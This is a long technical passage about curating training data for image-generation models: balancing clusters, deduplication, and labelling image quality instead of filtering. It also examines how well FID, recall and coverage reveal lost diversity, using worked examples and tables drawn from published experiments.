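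*Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (Briq, Kamp and colleagues, 2026), a longer conference paper, extends these experiments. It found that the balanced half of CelebA-HQ also beat the full set at a higher resolution, with an FID of 24.99 against 27.06, and with a different image encoder, at 26.00 against 27.68. The paper does not report results for a random half in either test. Pruning CelebA-HQ also involved a slight trade-off between precision and recall that was not visible in the FID scores.

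The conference paper makes the large ImageNet gains from 2024 look less impressive. After 200,000 updates, every subset, including the random ones, gave a better FID than the full dataset. A model trained on a balanced quarter of the images stayed slightly ahead for longer, but its advantage had shrunk by 600,000 updates. The model trained on a balanced 5% improved fastest at first, then started to get worse before 200,000 updates. The 5-point gain in 2024 was measured after only 120,000 updates, so much of it may reflect faster learning instead of a better final model.

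Selecting typical images doesn't always help either. On FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, Briq and colleagues got better results from the images furthest from the cluster centres than from the nearest ones.

### Why crowded regions can lose images cheaply

Flow matching offers a theoretical reason to take images from the crowded clusters first. In training, the procedure draws random noise $z$ and an image $x$ and moves along the straight line between them, $(1-t)z+tx$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. With a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_n$, there is an exact formula for the best direction to move from any point $y$:

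$$u(y,t)=\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,\frac{x_i-y}{1-t},\qquad \lambda_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y-t\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right).$$

The formula averages the directions towards all the training images, with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Images that fit the current point $y$ best get the most weight, and often a single image gets most of it. If pruning removes that image but leaves similar ones, one of them gets most of the weight instead and the path ends somewhere similar. If pruning removes every image in that region, the path has to end somewhere quite different.

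Briq and colleagues followed this formula from 1,000 starting points and deleted up to 90% of the training images at random. Among starting points whose original final image survived the deletion, fewer than 3% ended at a different image. This is only indirect evidence about real models, because a model that followed the formula exactly would reproduce its training images.

Experiments with trained networks suggest the same, though. The researchers trained one model on the balanced half nearest the cluster centres and another on the balanced half furthest from them. The two models usually produced similar faces from the same noise, with an average similarity of 0.74 on a face-recognition measure, compared with 0.37 for unrelated faces. When the researchers removed all the images of men or all the images of women, the noise that had produced the missing group produced different people, while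 the other faces mostly stayed similar.

This supports thinning the crowded clusters and keeping at least some images in the sparse ones, but it doesn't show that every cluster needs the same number.

### Caps and partial balancing

A curator who wants rare kinds to be more prominent, but can't afford to discard 89% of the data, can stop short of equal shares. The simplest compromise is a cap. Each cluster contributes at most $n$ images, and smaller clusters contribute everything they have:

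$$m_j=\min(n,s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the size of cluster $j$ and $m_j$ is the number of images kept. To reach a target size, the curator adjusts $n$ until the total comes out right.

Another compromise makes the number of images kept from cluster $j$ proportional to $s_j^{\alpha}$, where $s_j$ is the cluster's size. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives equal shares, and $\alpha=1$ gives the original proportions. At $\alpha=0.5$, a cluster four times as large as another contributes twice as many images. The table applies these rules to the example with three clusters.

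| Rule | From 10,000 | From 3,000 | From 500 | Total kept | Smallest cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 10,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 13,500 | 3.7% |
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 33.3% |
| Square root, $\alpha=0.5$ | 2,236 | 1,225 | 500 | 3,961 | 12.6% |
| Cap of 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 11.1% |
| Cap that keeps half | 3,250 | 3,000 | 500 | 6,750 | 7.4% |

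All of these rules keep the 500 rare images but differ in how many common images they keep. A cap also avoids the stray-cluster problem, because a cluster of 20 images would contribute its 20. With a fixed training budget, the cap that keeps half the images still doubles the rare cluster's share of training.

### Why ordinary k-means cannot balance a web collection

Taking equal shares from every cluster balances the subjects of the images only if each subject has about the same number of clusters. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary k-means does not achieve this. When a collection of web images was divided into 10,000 clusters, about 300 of them showed websites, so taking the same number of images from every cluster would have given websites about 300 shares.

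This happens because k-means minimises the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres. A large group adds a lot to that sum even when its members are close together, so k-means can often reduce the sum more by splitting a common subject than by separating two rare ones. Vo and colleagues give an example on a number line, with 5,000 points between 0.9 and 1.1, two points at 2 and two at 3. A person would put the three centres at 1, 2 and 3. K-means instead splits the large group in two and merges the two small ones, because this cuts the sum to about a third.

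When k-means uses many clusters, the density of its centres is roughly proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$, where $p$ is the density of the data and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If one region is 100 times as dense as another, it gets about 4.6 times as many centres per unit of space in one dimension, but about 99 times as many in 1,000 dimensions. In a high-dimensional embedding space, taking equal shares from every k-means cluster therefore mostly preserves the imbalance it is supposed to correct.

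Vo and colleagues address this with hierarchical k-means, which clusters the centres of earlier clusters. They applied it to 743 million web images:

1. K-means divides the images into 10 million small clusters.
2. It then groups the centres of those clusters into 500,000 larger clusters, the centres of these into 50,000, and those into 10,000. A subject with thousands of small clusters can now end up in a few large ones.
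3. At each of the three upper levels, the procedure picks a few members near the centre of each cluster, runs k-means again on this more even sample, and reassigns all the members to the new centres. It does this ten times.
4. The curator divides the target number of images among the top clusters using the cap formula, then divides each cluster's allowance among its subclusters in the same way, down to the individual images.

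The last step balances subjects at several levels, for example between animals and vehicles and also between dogs and spiders.

Vo and colleagues tested the method by training networks to recognise images, not generate them. Features learned from the balanced set of 100 million images beat those from the full collection on most tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that recognition models find difficult, accuracy was 46.9% with the raw data, 58.0% after balancing with ordinary k-means and 66.4% with four-level k-means. But the result depended heavily on the embedding. When the embedding network was trained on the raw web collection, accuracy after balancing was 39.6%, worse than with no balancing.

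Balancing also had a drawback for common subjects. Nine of the 50 largest clusters showed bedrooms, other interiors or buildings, and together held over 35 million images, about 5% of the collection. Balancing kept only around 600,000 of these, or 0.6% of the new set. Features trained on the new set did slightly worse at estimating depth and labelling the parts of a scene, tasks for which images of rooms and buildings are useful. An image generator might also get worse at bedrooms, which would matter if users often asked for them.

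Vo and colleagues got better results by choosing random images from each small cluster than by choosing those closest to its centre. Combining balanced clusters with random selection seems particularly attractive for image generation because it protects rare subjects without keeping only their most typical examples.

Developers of image generators have begun to use related methods. *WeLM-Image* describes rebalancing 600 million filtered images using visual clusters and a vocabulary of named concepts. *MegaStyle* (2026), which describes a dataset of artistic styles, applies four-level k-means to text prompts instead of images, with 50,000 clusters at the bottom level and 1,000 at the top. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) uses tags instead of clusters. It gives each image up to 15 tags from a set of more than 280,000, then resamples the images so that every tag appears and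 rare ones are emphasized. Tags make it easier to see what the curator is balancing, but resampling by tag can't protect a kind of image that has no tag.

### A cluster need not be a social group

Balancing clusters changes a group's share of the data only if the group is unevenly spread among them. If the group makes up a fraction $g_j$ of cluster $j$, and the curator takes equal random samples from all $k$ clusters, its expected new share is the plain average

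$$\pi'=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k g_j.$$

Suppose a minority accounts for 410 people in the collection of 13,500 images, or 3%. The effect of equal shares depends on where those images are:

| Where the 410 images are | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of every cluster | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 200, 60 and 150 in the large, middle and small clusters | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| All in the largest cluster | 3.0% | 1.4% |

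Drawing equally from every cluster can halve a minority's share of the data if k-means groups its members with a large majority. Keeping only the images nearest each centre could reduce it further, because minority images may look unusual within their cluster.

Whether clusters follow social groups depends partly on how many there are. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that generated faces separate by gender when they are divided into two clusters by their CLIP embeddings. Briq and colleagues saw much the same split on CelebA-HQ. Of the cluster counts they tried at 70% pruning, two also gave the best image quality. They still preferred 24, because two clusters can balance only one attribute. With 24, though, a cluster could represent a hairstyle, a pose or a backdrop just as well as a social group.

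The conference paper supplies the counts that were missing in 2024. A vision-language model labelled the perceived gender, age, skin tone and hair colour of 4,000 generated faces from each model. Briq and colleagues then measured how far each attribute was from an even split:

$$D=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of faces with value $v$ and $q(v)$ is the share it would have if all values were equally common. A perfectly even split scores 0.

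| Training images | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.044 | 0.608 | 0.123 | 0.844 |
| Proportional half | 0.043 | 0.664 | 0.127 | 0.619 |
| Balanced half | 0.016 | 0.575 | 0.098 | 0.571 |
| Half with the lowest loss | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.466 | 0.858 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.005 | – | – | – |

Balancing the clusters brought all four attributes closer to an even split than training on all the data did. The gender scores correspond to a change from roughly 65% women to 59%. The improvements in age and skin tone were small. Hair colour improved a lot, but proportional selection achieved most of that improvement too, so little of it can be attributed to balancing.

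Briq and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that balanced clustering was the most even on every attribute. For age, the model trained on the lowest-loss half scored 0.104, far better than the 0.575 for balanced clustering (lower is more even). That model's age and skin-tone scores may have been swapped by mistake, but its age score would then be 0.466, which is still better. The labels are also a computer's guesses about how people look, and they may be less accurate for some groups than for others.

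Balancing by gender labels evened out the genders better than clustering did. It produced about 55% women and left FID almost unchanged, at 24.3 against 24.24 for the full dataset. Repeating images of men during training, instead of discarding images of women, gave the same 55% and a slightly better score on a variant of FID that uses CLIP embeddings (5.40 against 5.62). But it took 120,000 updates, compared with 80,000 for the pruned model.

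Balancing a dataset by label becomes impractical when there are many attributes. Two genders, five age bands and six skin tones make 60 combinations, and adding seven hair colours raises this to 420. CelebA-HQ would average 67 training images per combination, and many combinations would have almost none. Clustering avoids this problem, but the curator has to check afterwards which groups it helped.

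### Deduplication as a mild form of balancing

Removing near-identical images also thins crowded regions, because it takes the most from subjects that appear many times in almost the same form and usually leaves isolated images alone. Suppose redundant copies make up 30% of the cluster of 10,000 images, 10% of the cluster of 3,000 and none of the cluster of 500. Deduplication would leave 7,000, 2,700 and 500 images. This discards 24% of the collection but raises the smallest cluster's share only from 3.7% to 4.9%, whereas equal shares would raise it to 33.3%.

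OpenAI removed a similar fraction of the training images for DALL-E 2, its 2022 text-to-image model, though its aim was to prevent memorisation. The company had generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred that reproduced a training image. Almost all were simple graphics with many near-copies in the dataset, such as the same clock showing different times.

Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of images would have taken a great deal of computation, so OpenAI divided the dataset into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each one. In a test on part of the data, 1,024 clusters caught 85% of the duplicate pairs. The two images in each remaining pair fell on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. Repeating the clustering on different random subsets moved those boundaries, and five clusterings together caught 97% of the pairs. If the clusters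 were similar in size, the five searches would take about one two-hundredth as many comparisons as a full search.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would harm the model, because many of the near-copies differed in meaningful ways. For example, a model might need many similar images of clocks to learn how to show different times. But when OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, with and without deduplication, human raters slightly preferred the images from the deduplicated one. When OpenAI then repeated the 50,000-prompt test, it found no reproduced training images.

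This is good evidence that a large web collection can lose many redundant images without becoming less useful. It is weaker evidence for balancing, because the comparison measured which images people preferred, not how well the model handled rare subjects. Deduplication can also leave a large imbalance in place. It would keep ten thousand clearly different portraits, however much they outnumber the street scenes, but could reduce a rare subject to a single image if the collection held only copies of one photograph of it. *IronViT* (2026), which concerns training data for image recognition, treats deduplication and balancing as separate steps. Its pipeline removes near-duplicates, then balances the remaining images using the hierarchical sampling of Vo and colleagues.

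## The case for keeping flawed images and labelling their quality

Balancing can protect a rare subject only if its images pass the quality filters. If most photographs of a rare bird are blurred or badly lit, a strict filter removes most of them. Some researchers therefore keep nearly every image and give the model a label describing the image's quality. They argue that a model can still learn the bird's shape from blurred photographs, and that once it has learned the difference between blurred and sharp pictures, it can produce a sharp one on request.

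In *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024) sorted training pairs into eight levels by how well the caption fitted the image, and gave the model the level as an extra input. They also trained a model without the three worst levels. On a set of everyday photographs, the labelled model scored higher than the filtered one on recall (0.078 against 0.061), the Coverage metric (0.315 against 0.233) and precision (0.373 against 0.281). Labelling therefore improved quality without reducing coverage, although both recalls are very low.

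### How LACON turns filters into labels

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *LACON*, use five signals that normally serve as filters. Their method has five steps:

1. Automatic tools score all 110 million training images for looks, watermark probability, sharpness, brightness and the entropy of the grey levels.
2. A small module converts each score $s$ into a vector. The aesthetic scale, for example, has ten fixed points $p_i$ at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and the network learns a vector $c_i$ for each. The score's own vector is a weighted average, $$e=\sum_i w_i c_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-p_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$ where $\sigma$ is half the distance between neighbouring points and the weights add up to 1.
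3. The five vectors join the pieces of the noisy image as input to the network. The text prompt enters separately.
4. The network trains as usual, except that it now sees the labels as well as the prompt. It can learn that watermarks go with a high watermark score.
5. At generation time, the user sets the labels to good values, such as a high aesthetic score and a low watermark score.

An aesthetic score of 6.2 gets about 67% of its vector from the point at 6.5 and 30% from the point at 5.5, so images with similar scores get similar labels. When Liang and colleagues used hard bins instead of this smoothing, the model's GenEval score fell from 71.6 to 69.8 out of 100.

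LACON can generate images in two ways. The standard one, LACON-S, keeps the labels fixed and applies ordinary guidance to the prompt. LACON-A also pushes the image towards each of the five good labels separately, so it needs seven predictions per step, while ordinary guidance needs two.

### LACON against filtered training

Liang and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on the full set and on five filtered versions of it. Every run used the same training compute, 150,000 updates of 2,048 images, which meant about three passes over the full set or 56 over the strictest selection. DPG tests how well a model follows long, detailed prompts.

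| Training images | Quality labels | GenEval | DPG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
| 30% | No | 62.1 | 73.6 | 13.7 |
| 50% | No | 64.5 | 74.5 | 13.4 |
| 65% | No | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| 80% | No | 67.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| 100% | No | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |
| 100% | Yes, LACON-S | 70.9 | 77.3 | 12.0 |
| 100% | Yes, LACON-A | 71.6 | 78.1 | 11.2 |

Without labels, mild filtering helped slightly and strict filtering did a lot of harm. Training on the full set with quality labels beat the best filter on all three scores. LACON-S is the fairer comparison, because LACON-A also uses more compute at generation time. The result held for a smaller model and for two models that generate images piece by piece instead of by diffusion.

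Users of ordinary models often list unwanted features, such as "watermark" or "ugly", in a negative prompt. Liang and colleagues tried this on the model trained on all the images without quality labels, and its GenEval score rose only from 67.0 to 67.1. The labels therefore seem to do something that a negative prompt can't.

The FID gain is less convincing than the other two because the reference set is again MJHQ-30K, whose polished pictures favour a model asked for high aesthetic scores.

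The experiment also lacks an important control. Unlike the best filtered model, LACON uses labels and trains on the other 35% of the images. Liang and colleagues do not report results for a labelled model trained on only the filtered 65%. If that model had also scored about 71, the improvement would have come from the labels alone.

They also did not measure performance on rare subjects, although better performance there is the main argument for keeping flawed images. They show side-by-side pictures for four prompts, including a morpho butterfly, mineral terraces, and a wolf with a camel, and the pictures from the model trained with quality labels look better. Because these are only four hand-picked examples, the claim about rare subjects still rests mostly on argument.

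### A harmless-looking filter that removed text

An ablation in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* gives stronger evidence that filters can remove a whole skill. MOSS-Image is a model for posters, infographics and other pictures with a lot of writing. Early in the project, its developers trained two identical small models for 1.6 million steps each, at 256×256 pixels. One learned from 1.18 billion web images. The other learned from the 513 million that also passed an extra filter, which required:

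- at least 192 pixels on each side, and a width-to-height ratio between 0.33 and 3
- brightness between 0.1 and 0.9, and saturation below 0.8
- entropy of at least 4
- watermarks on less than a tenth of the image
- a "natural score" of at least 0.2

The table gives the final scores. OneIG is the average of scores for prompt-following, text rendering, reasoning, style and diversity. FDR6-LAION is a metric related to FID that combines six embeddings.

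| Score | Without the extra filter | With the extra filter |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 82.420 | 82.411 |
| GenEval | 0.6484 | 0.6244 |
| OneIG | 0.4363 | 0.3482 |
| Text rendering (part of OneIG) | 0.5243 | 0.1180 |
| FDR6-LAION (lower is better) | 2.4126 | 3.2184 |

The text rendering score fell by more than three quarters, which accounts for over 90% of the drop in the OneIG score. A developer who checked only DPG-Bench would have seen no difference.

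None of the rules is specifically about writing, but several probably remove images that contain it. For example, a white page with black lettering on 5% of its area has an average brightness of 0.95, which is too high. If entropy is measured in bits over the grey levels, the page scores about 0.3, far below the minimum of 4. It fails both rules however legible it is, and a long banner would fail the rule on shape. The developers did not test the rules one by one, so nobody knows which did the damage. But the result shows that a curator can't judge a filter by its thresholds and has to check what kinds of image it removes.

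Still, each model was trained only once, and both are much smaller than the final one. The fall in text rendering is too large to be chance, but the GenEval gap of 0.024 might be noise. The developers warn that FDR6-LAION may be unfair when the training sets differ. They did not train a model on a random subset of 513 million images for comparison, but a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the results because the filtered model saw each image only about three times. The "unfiltered" images had already passed their source's checks for unsafe content and watermarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about raw web data.

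The developers dropped the extra filter for the final model and described watermarks, blurry faces and compression damage in the captions, under the motto "annotate rather than filter". The ablation supports keeping the images, but it didn't test whether describing their flaws helped.

*MONET*, by contrast, reports a result that favours filtering. Its developers trained one model on their 103.8 million curated images and another on 103.8 million drawn at random from the original 2.9 billion. The model trained on the curated set had clearly better GenEval, caption-match and aesthetic scores. However, the pipeline also wrote new captions and added synthetic images (about 13% of the final set), so filtering may explain only part of the improvement.

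### Using flawed images only where the flaws are invisible

With labels, the network has to work out for itself what a blurred photograph can teach. Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, decide this before training. When a diffusion model works on a very noisy picture, it settles the overall composition. It adds fine detail only when little noise is left. Blur destroys fine detail and leaves the composition alone, so under enough noise a blurred photograph looks just like a sharp one. Their method works as follows:

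1. The curator picks out some good images and some flawed ones, for example with a quality score.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two apart at every level of noise.
3. For each flawed image, the procedure finds the lowest noise level at which the classifier is nearly reduced to guessing and gives the image about a 45% chance of being good.
4. It adds that much noise to the image permanently, and the model trains on the result only at higher noise levels. Good images serve at every level.

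The loss needs a small change. Let $x_{\min}$ be the flawed image after step 4, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_{\min}$, and let $x_t$ be the same picture with more noise, $\sigma_t$. If $h_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the clean picture, the loss is

$$\lVert \alpha\,h_\theta(x_t,t)+(1-\alpha)\,x_t-x_{\min}\rVert_2^2,\qquad \alpha=1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The blend on the left predicts the image as it would look at noise level $\sigma_{\min}$, where good and flawed images are almost indistinguishable, so the network never has to reproduce the blur. For a good image, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary loss.

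Daras and colleagues also prove a limit on the error this can introduce. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of good and flawed images, and $p_\sigma$ and $q_\sigma$ are the same distributions after adding noise, then

$$d(p_\sigma,q_\sigma)\le\frac{D}{2\sigma}\,d(p,q),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two images. Doubling the noise halves the bound. The flawed images introduce a bias that shrinks with noise but never vanishes, and in return the model has more images to learn from. Above some noise level the trade is worth making.

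The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, after 90% of them had been blurred. The table gives the FID against the original sharp images.

| Strength of blur | Sharp 10% only | All images treated alike | Ambient Diffusion Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.79 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 8.79 | 11.42 | 5.34 |
| 0.8 | 8.79 | 28.26 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 8.79 | 45.32 | 6.16 |

With the mildest blur, training on all the images was far better than filtering, and the new method added almost nothing. With strong blur, training on all the images gave very poor results and filtering was a reasonable choice, but the new method still did better than filtering.

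The method suits flaws in fine detail, such as blur and JPEG damage. Fog, colour shifts, low contrast and missing regions remain visible under much more noise. Hiding them may take so much noise that the model learns almost nothing from the image, and the method then has nearly the same effect as removing the image.

Gains on real collections were smaller. On ImageNet, Daras and colleagues treated the top 10% of images by a quality score as good. With guidance, the largest model's FID against held-out images improved from 2.73 to 2.68, and to 2.53 when they also used sharp patches from otherwise poor images.

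Their text-to-image experiment is more relevant here because it measured diversity. More than a quarter of the training images came from DiffusionDB, which was made with an outdated generator. Using these images only at high noise improved FID from 12.37 to 10.61. An alternative, a final round of tuning on the best images, gave a slightly better FID of 10.27. But its Vendi score, which measures diversity, was 3.22, against 3.65 for the model that used all the images. This suggests that quality tuning reduces variety, which Emu and the two Alchemist papers didn't measure in this way. The prompts for the Vendi comparison came from DiffusionDB, so the difference might be smaller on other prompts.

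### What a request for high quality brings back

Most users will ask for good images, which weakens the case for labels. Suppose 80 of the 100 street photographs in the invented collection are blurred, and so are 90 of the 900 portraits. A sharpness filter would leave 20 street photographs and 810 portraits, cutting the street share from 10% to 2.4%. With perfect labels, a model could train on all 1,000 images. But if a user asks it for a sharp picture without naming a subject, it should produce a street photograph 2.4% of the time, just as the filtered model should, because that is the street share among the sharp images.

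Including "street" in the prompt avoids this problem, but only for the property it names. If the blurred photographs were mostly night scenes, sharp streets would mostly appear in daylight unless the user also asked for night. The labelled model may still draw streets better than the filtered one because it was trained on 100 of them instead of 20, and the user can lower the quality setting to get the original mix back.

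In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) present a model that takes seven quality scores as labels. They prove that an ideal version preserves the full diversity of the data if the labels vary as they do in the training set. The model's default settings do not meet this condition because they fix all seven scores at the maximum, and guidance then pushes the images further in that direction.

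MIRO also shows how a label can carry over the bias of the network that assigned it. Asking for beauty made a version with only an aesthetic label worse at drawing what the prompt described. It scored 33 on GenEval, while an unlabelled model scored 52. With all seven labels and better captions, the score was 68, and it rose to 75 when the researchers lowered the aesthetic request to 0.625 of the maximum. Users can make this correction only after they notice the bias. The earlier paper on caption match also warns that unreliable scores can bias the model.

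The benefit of labels may also depend on the data. MIRO's training set included LAION images already selected for high aesthetic scores, so the experiments did not test the value of the worst images. In *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), adding MIRO's labels raised GenEval by 5 points, less than in the original experiments. An image-mixing technique called CutMix helped more than the labels.

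### The cost of keeping everything

Training on more images need not take more compute if the number of updates is fixed, as in LACON. But the images still need storage and captions. Building *MONET* took about 175,000 graphics-processor hours, 79% of them for writing captions. Captioning all 2.9 billion original images at the same rate would take nearly 4 million hours. Scoring quality takes much less compute, so a developer could label the quality of every image and write new captions for only some.

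*Mage-Flow* describes a compromise in which its developers filter first and then add the kinds of images that the web data lacks, including rare objects, unusual styles and synthetic pictures of text in many fonts and languages. This could repair the damage seen in the MOSS-Image ablation, but only if the developers know what is missing. A moderate share of synthetic images need not reduce variety. In *MONET*'s ImageNet test, a diversity measure stayed at 0.59 with up to 75% synthetic images and fell to 0.47 only at 100%.

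Some images have to be removed, however useful they are for training. Illegal and unsafe content is the clearest case, because the model could still produce it if it were only labelled. *MONET*'s safety filters removed about 2.5 million images, or 2.1% of the pool at that stage, so a developer can delete such content and keep nearly everything else. Removing it can still affect ordinary subjects, though. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that child-safety filters also changed how models depicted playgrounds and mothers.

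## Do the standard scores show lost diversity?

A filter that removes a subject can also improve a model's FID. Much of the evidence on pruning consists of FID, sometimes with precision and recall. Losing a small group worsens these scores so little that a moderate gain in sharpness can cancel the effect.

### A lost group in one dimension

Suppose the embedding of each image is a single number. Of the real images, 95% belong to a large group centred on 0 and 5% to a small group centred on 4, and each group has variance 1. The overall mean is 0.2. The overall variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, $1+0.95\times0.05\times4^2=1.76$, so the standard deviation is 1.327. In one dimension, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

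| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real data | 0.2 | 1.327 | 0 |
| Drops the small group | 0 | 1 | 0.147 |
| Covers both groups but adds noise of variance 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.806 | 0.229 |
| Clean, but draws both groups equally often | 2 | 2.236 | 4.067 |

The model that omits the small group scores better than the noisy model that keeps it. The two would tie if the noisy model's noise variance were reduced to about 1.16. The clean model that samples both groups equally has by far the worst score, almost 28 times that of the model missing the small group.

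These rankings reflect real differences, since the noisy model's images are worse and the equal mix is far from the original one. But a developer who sees only the scores 0.147 and 0.229 can't tell that the better one belongs to a model that is missing a group.

FID also leaves out everything except means and covariances. A model whose outputs formed a single bell curve with the same mean (0.2) and variance (1.76) as the real images would score a perfect 0, even though only about 0.2% of its outputs would lie above 4, compared with 2.5% of the real images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a Gaussian distribution and a uniform cube that share a mean and covariance.

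They also tested the scores on real ImageNet photographs instead of generated images, so that image quality could not vary. The FID of 50,000 photographs was 0.76 with all 1,000 classes equally common and 7.80 with half the classes missing. FID therefore rises when many classes are lost, but a gain in image quality can lower it by as much. In the 64×64 experiment by DeVries and colleagues, density-based selection improved FID by 8.8 points, more than the 7 points added here by removing half of ImageNet's classes. FID changes from different experiments can't simply be added together, but the comparison shows how much lost variety an improvement of that size could hide.

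Published models show the same problem. BigGAN has a better FID (6.67) than the newer generator IMM does when it generates images in a single step (8.11). But with DINOv2 embeddings, BigGAN's recall is only 0.06, compared with 0.38 for IMM. Vashist and colleagues print random samples from both, and IMM's are visibly more varied.

### Which images should the score compare against?

DeVries and colleagues scored their pruned models against the original training distribution. The one-dimensional example shows what would happen with a pruned reference set, which contains only the large group, or a balanced one, which contains equal numbers from both groups.

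| Model | FID against pruned reference | FID against balanced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original data | 0.147 | 4.067 |
| Drops the small group | 0 | 5.528 |
| Covers both groups but adds noise | 0.689 | 3.425 |
| Clean, equal groups | 5.528 | 0 |

When the pruned dataset is the reference, a model that omits the removed group can get a perfect score, while a model faithful to the original data looks flawed. Using the original dataset as the reference reveals the loss, but it also worsens the score when a curator has corrected an imbalance. This makes it hard to interpret the worse FID that Briq and colleagues found after balancing CelebA-HQ.

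Using a balanced reference set doesn't fully solve the problem either. The noisy model then scores better than the faithful one, because the added noise happens to widen the spread of its outputs, bringing it closer to that of the balanced set.

The choice of reference set also affects whether FID mainly tracks quality or variety. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for six reference sets, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images, as scored by a network that predicts human preferences. FID also improved on the two sets of faces but got worse on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of everyday photographs.

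They then measured how much of the variation in FID precision or recall alone could account for.

| Reference set | Share explained by precision | Share explained by recall |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 95% | 0.1% |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | 73% | 2.5% |
| FFHQ (faces) | 99% | 67% |
| COCO | 68% | 83% |
| Flickr30K | 31% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 95% |

On CelebA-HQ and MJHQ-30K, recall accounted for almost none of the changes in FID. Researchers have used both sets to judge pruning and filtering, and a stable FID on either may be very weak evidence that variety was preserved. These findings are limited, though, because the result for each set comes from only eight settings of one generator, and Lee and Pak varied the number of denoising steps, not the training data.

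They attribute the pattern to how tightly each reference set clusters in embedding space. The tightness of clustering accounts for about 71% of the differences between datasets in how FID responds to extra steps, but it can't be the whole explanation. MJHQ-30K is more spread out than ImageNet or COCO by their density measure, yet its FID followed precision.

Lee and Pak recommend concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ. These sets make sense for judging image quality but would be poor for detecting lost diversity, because FID on them mostly follows precision.

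### What Inception-v3 misses

How much FID rises when a group is dropped depends on how far apart the embedding places the groups. If the small group in the example were centred on 8 instead of 4, dropping it would raise FID to 1.18, eight times as much. If the embedding placed both groups at 0, dropping one would not raise FID at all. Inception-v3 was trained to separate ImageNet's object categories, so it may not separate the groups a curator cares about.

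Generators can now also score well on FID without making images as realistic as photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found that ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Many recent generators have a lower (better) FID, but human raters preferred the real images even to those of the strongest generator in the study.

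Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimise FID directly and showed how far it can diverge from image quality. One generator, JiT-B, normally needs many steps to make an image. After the extra training it needed only one, and its FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, but its average score across six embeddings, including Inception-v3, worsened from 15.65 to 22.48.

This average is the FDr⁶ score. For each embedding $\phi_i$, it divides the Fréchet distance (FD) from the generated images $G$ to the training images $T$ by the distance from the validation images $V$ to the training images:

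$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi_i}(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi_i}(V,T)}.$$

Real validation images have an FDr⁶ of 1. Using six embeddings makes it less likely that a flaw will go undetected in all of them. However, FDr⁶ still compares only means and covariances and combines fidelity with diversity, so the loss of a small group can still have little effect on the score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and say that the score should not replace human evaluation.

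### Why recall can miss a missing group

Recall separates coverage from quality, but it is an average over all the real images. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of them and has recall $R_g$, the total is

$$R=\sum_g \pi_g R_g.$$

When a group with a 5% share vanishes, overall recall can fall by at most 0.05, and it falls by that much only if the model covered the group perfectly before. If recall was 0.60 in both groups, overall recall falls to 0.57. If recall in the large group also rises to 0.64, overall recall becomes 0.608, which looks like a slight improvement.

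The Coverage metric is also an average over real images. Suppose its value is 0.80 in the large group and 0.60 in the small one, or 0.79 overall. After pruning, the generated images of the large group become more realistic and its value rises to 0.88, while the small group disappears from the output and its value falls to 0. The overall value still rises to 0.836. A similar effect may help explain why the Coverage metric rose in DeVries and colleagues' experiments while recall fell. The images that replaced broken outputs fell inside more of the spheres around real images.

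Recall often falls by less than the formula suggests, because the spheres used to measure it are so large. When Vashist and colleagues removed half the ImageNet classes, recall fell only from 0.711 to 0.558. If the remaining classes kept a recall of 0.711, photographs from the missing classes still had a recall of about 0.4, so spheres around images of other classes must have covered some of them.

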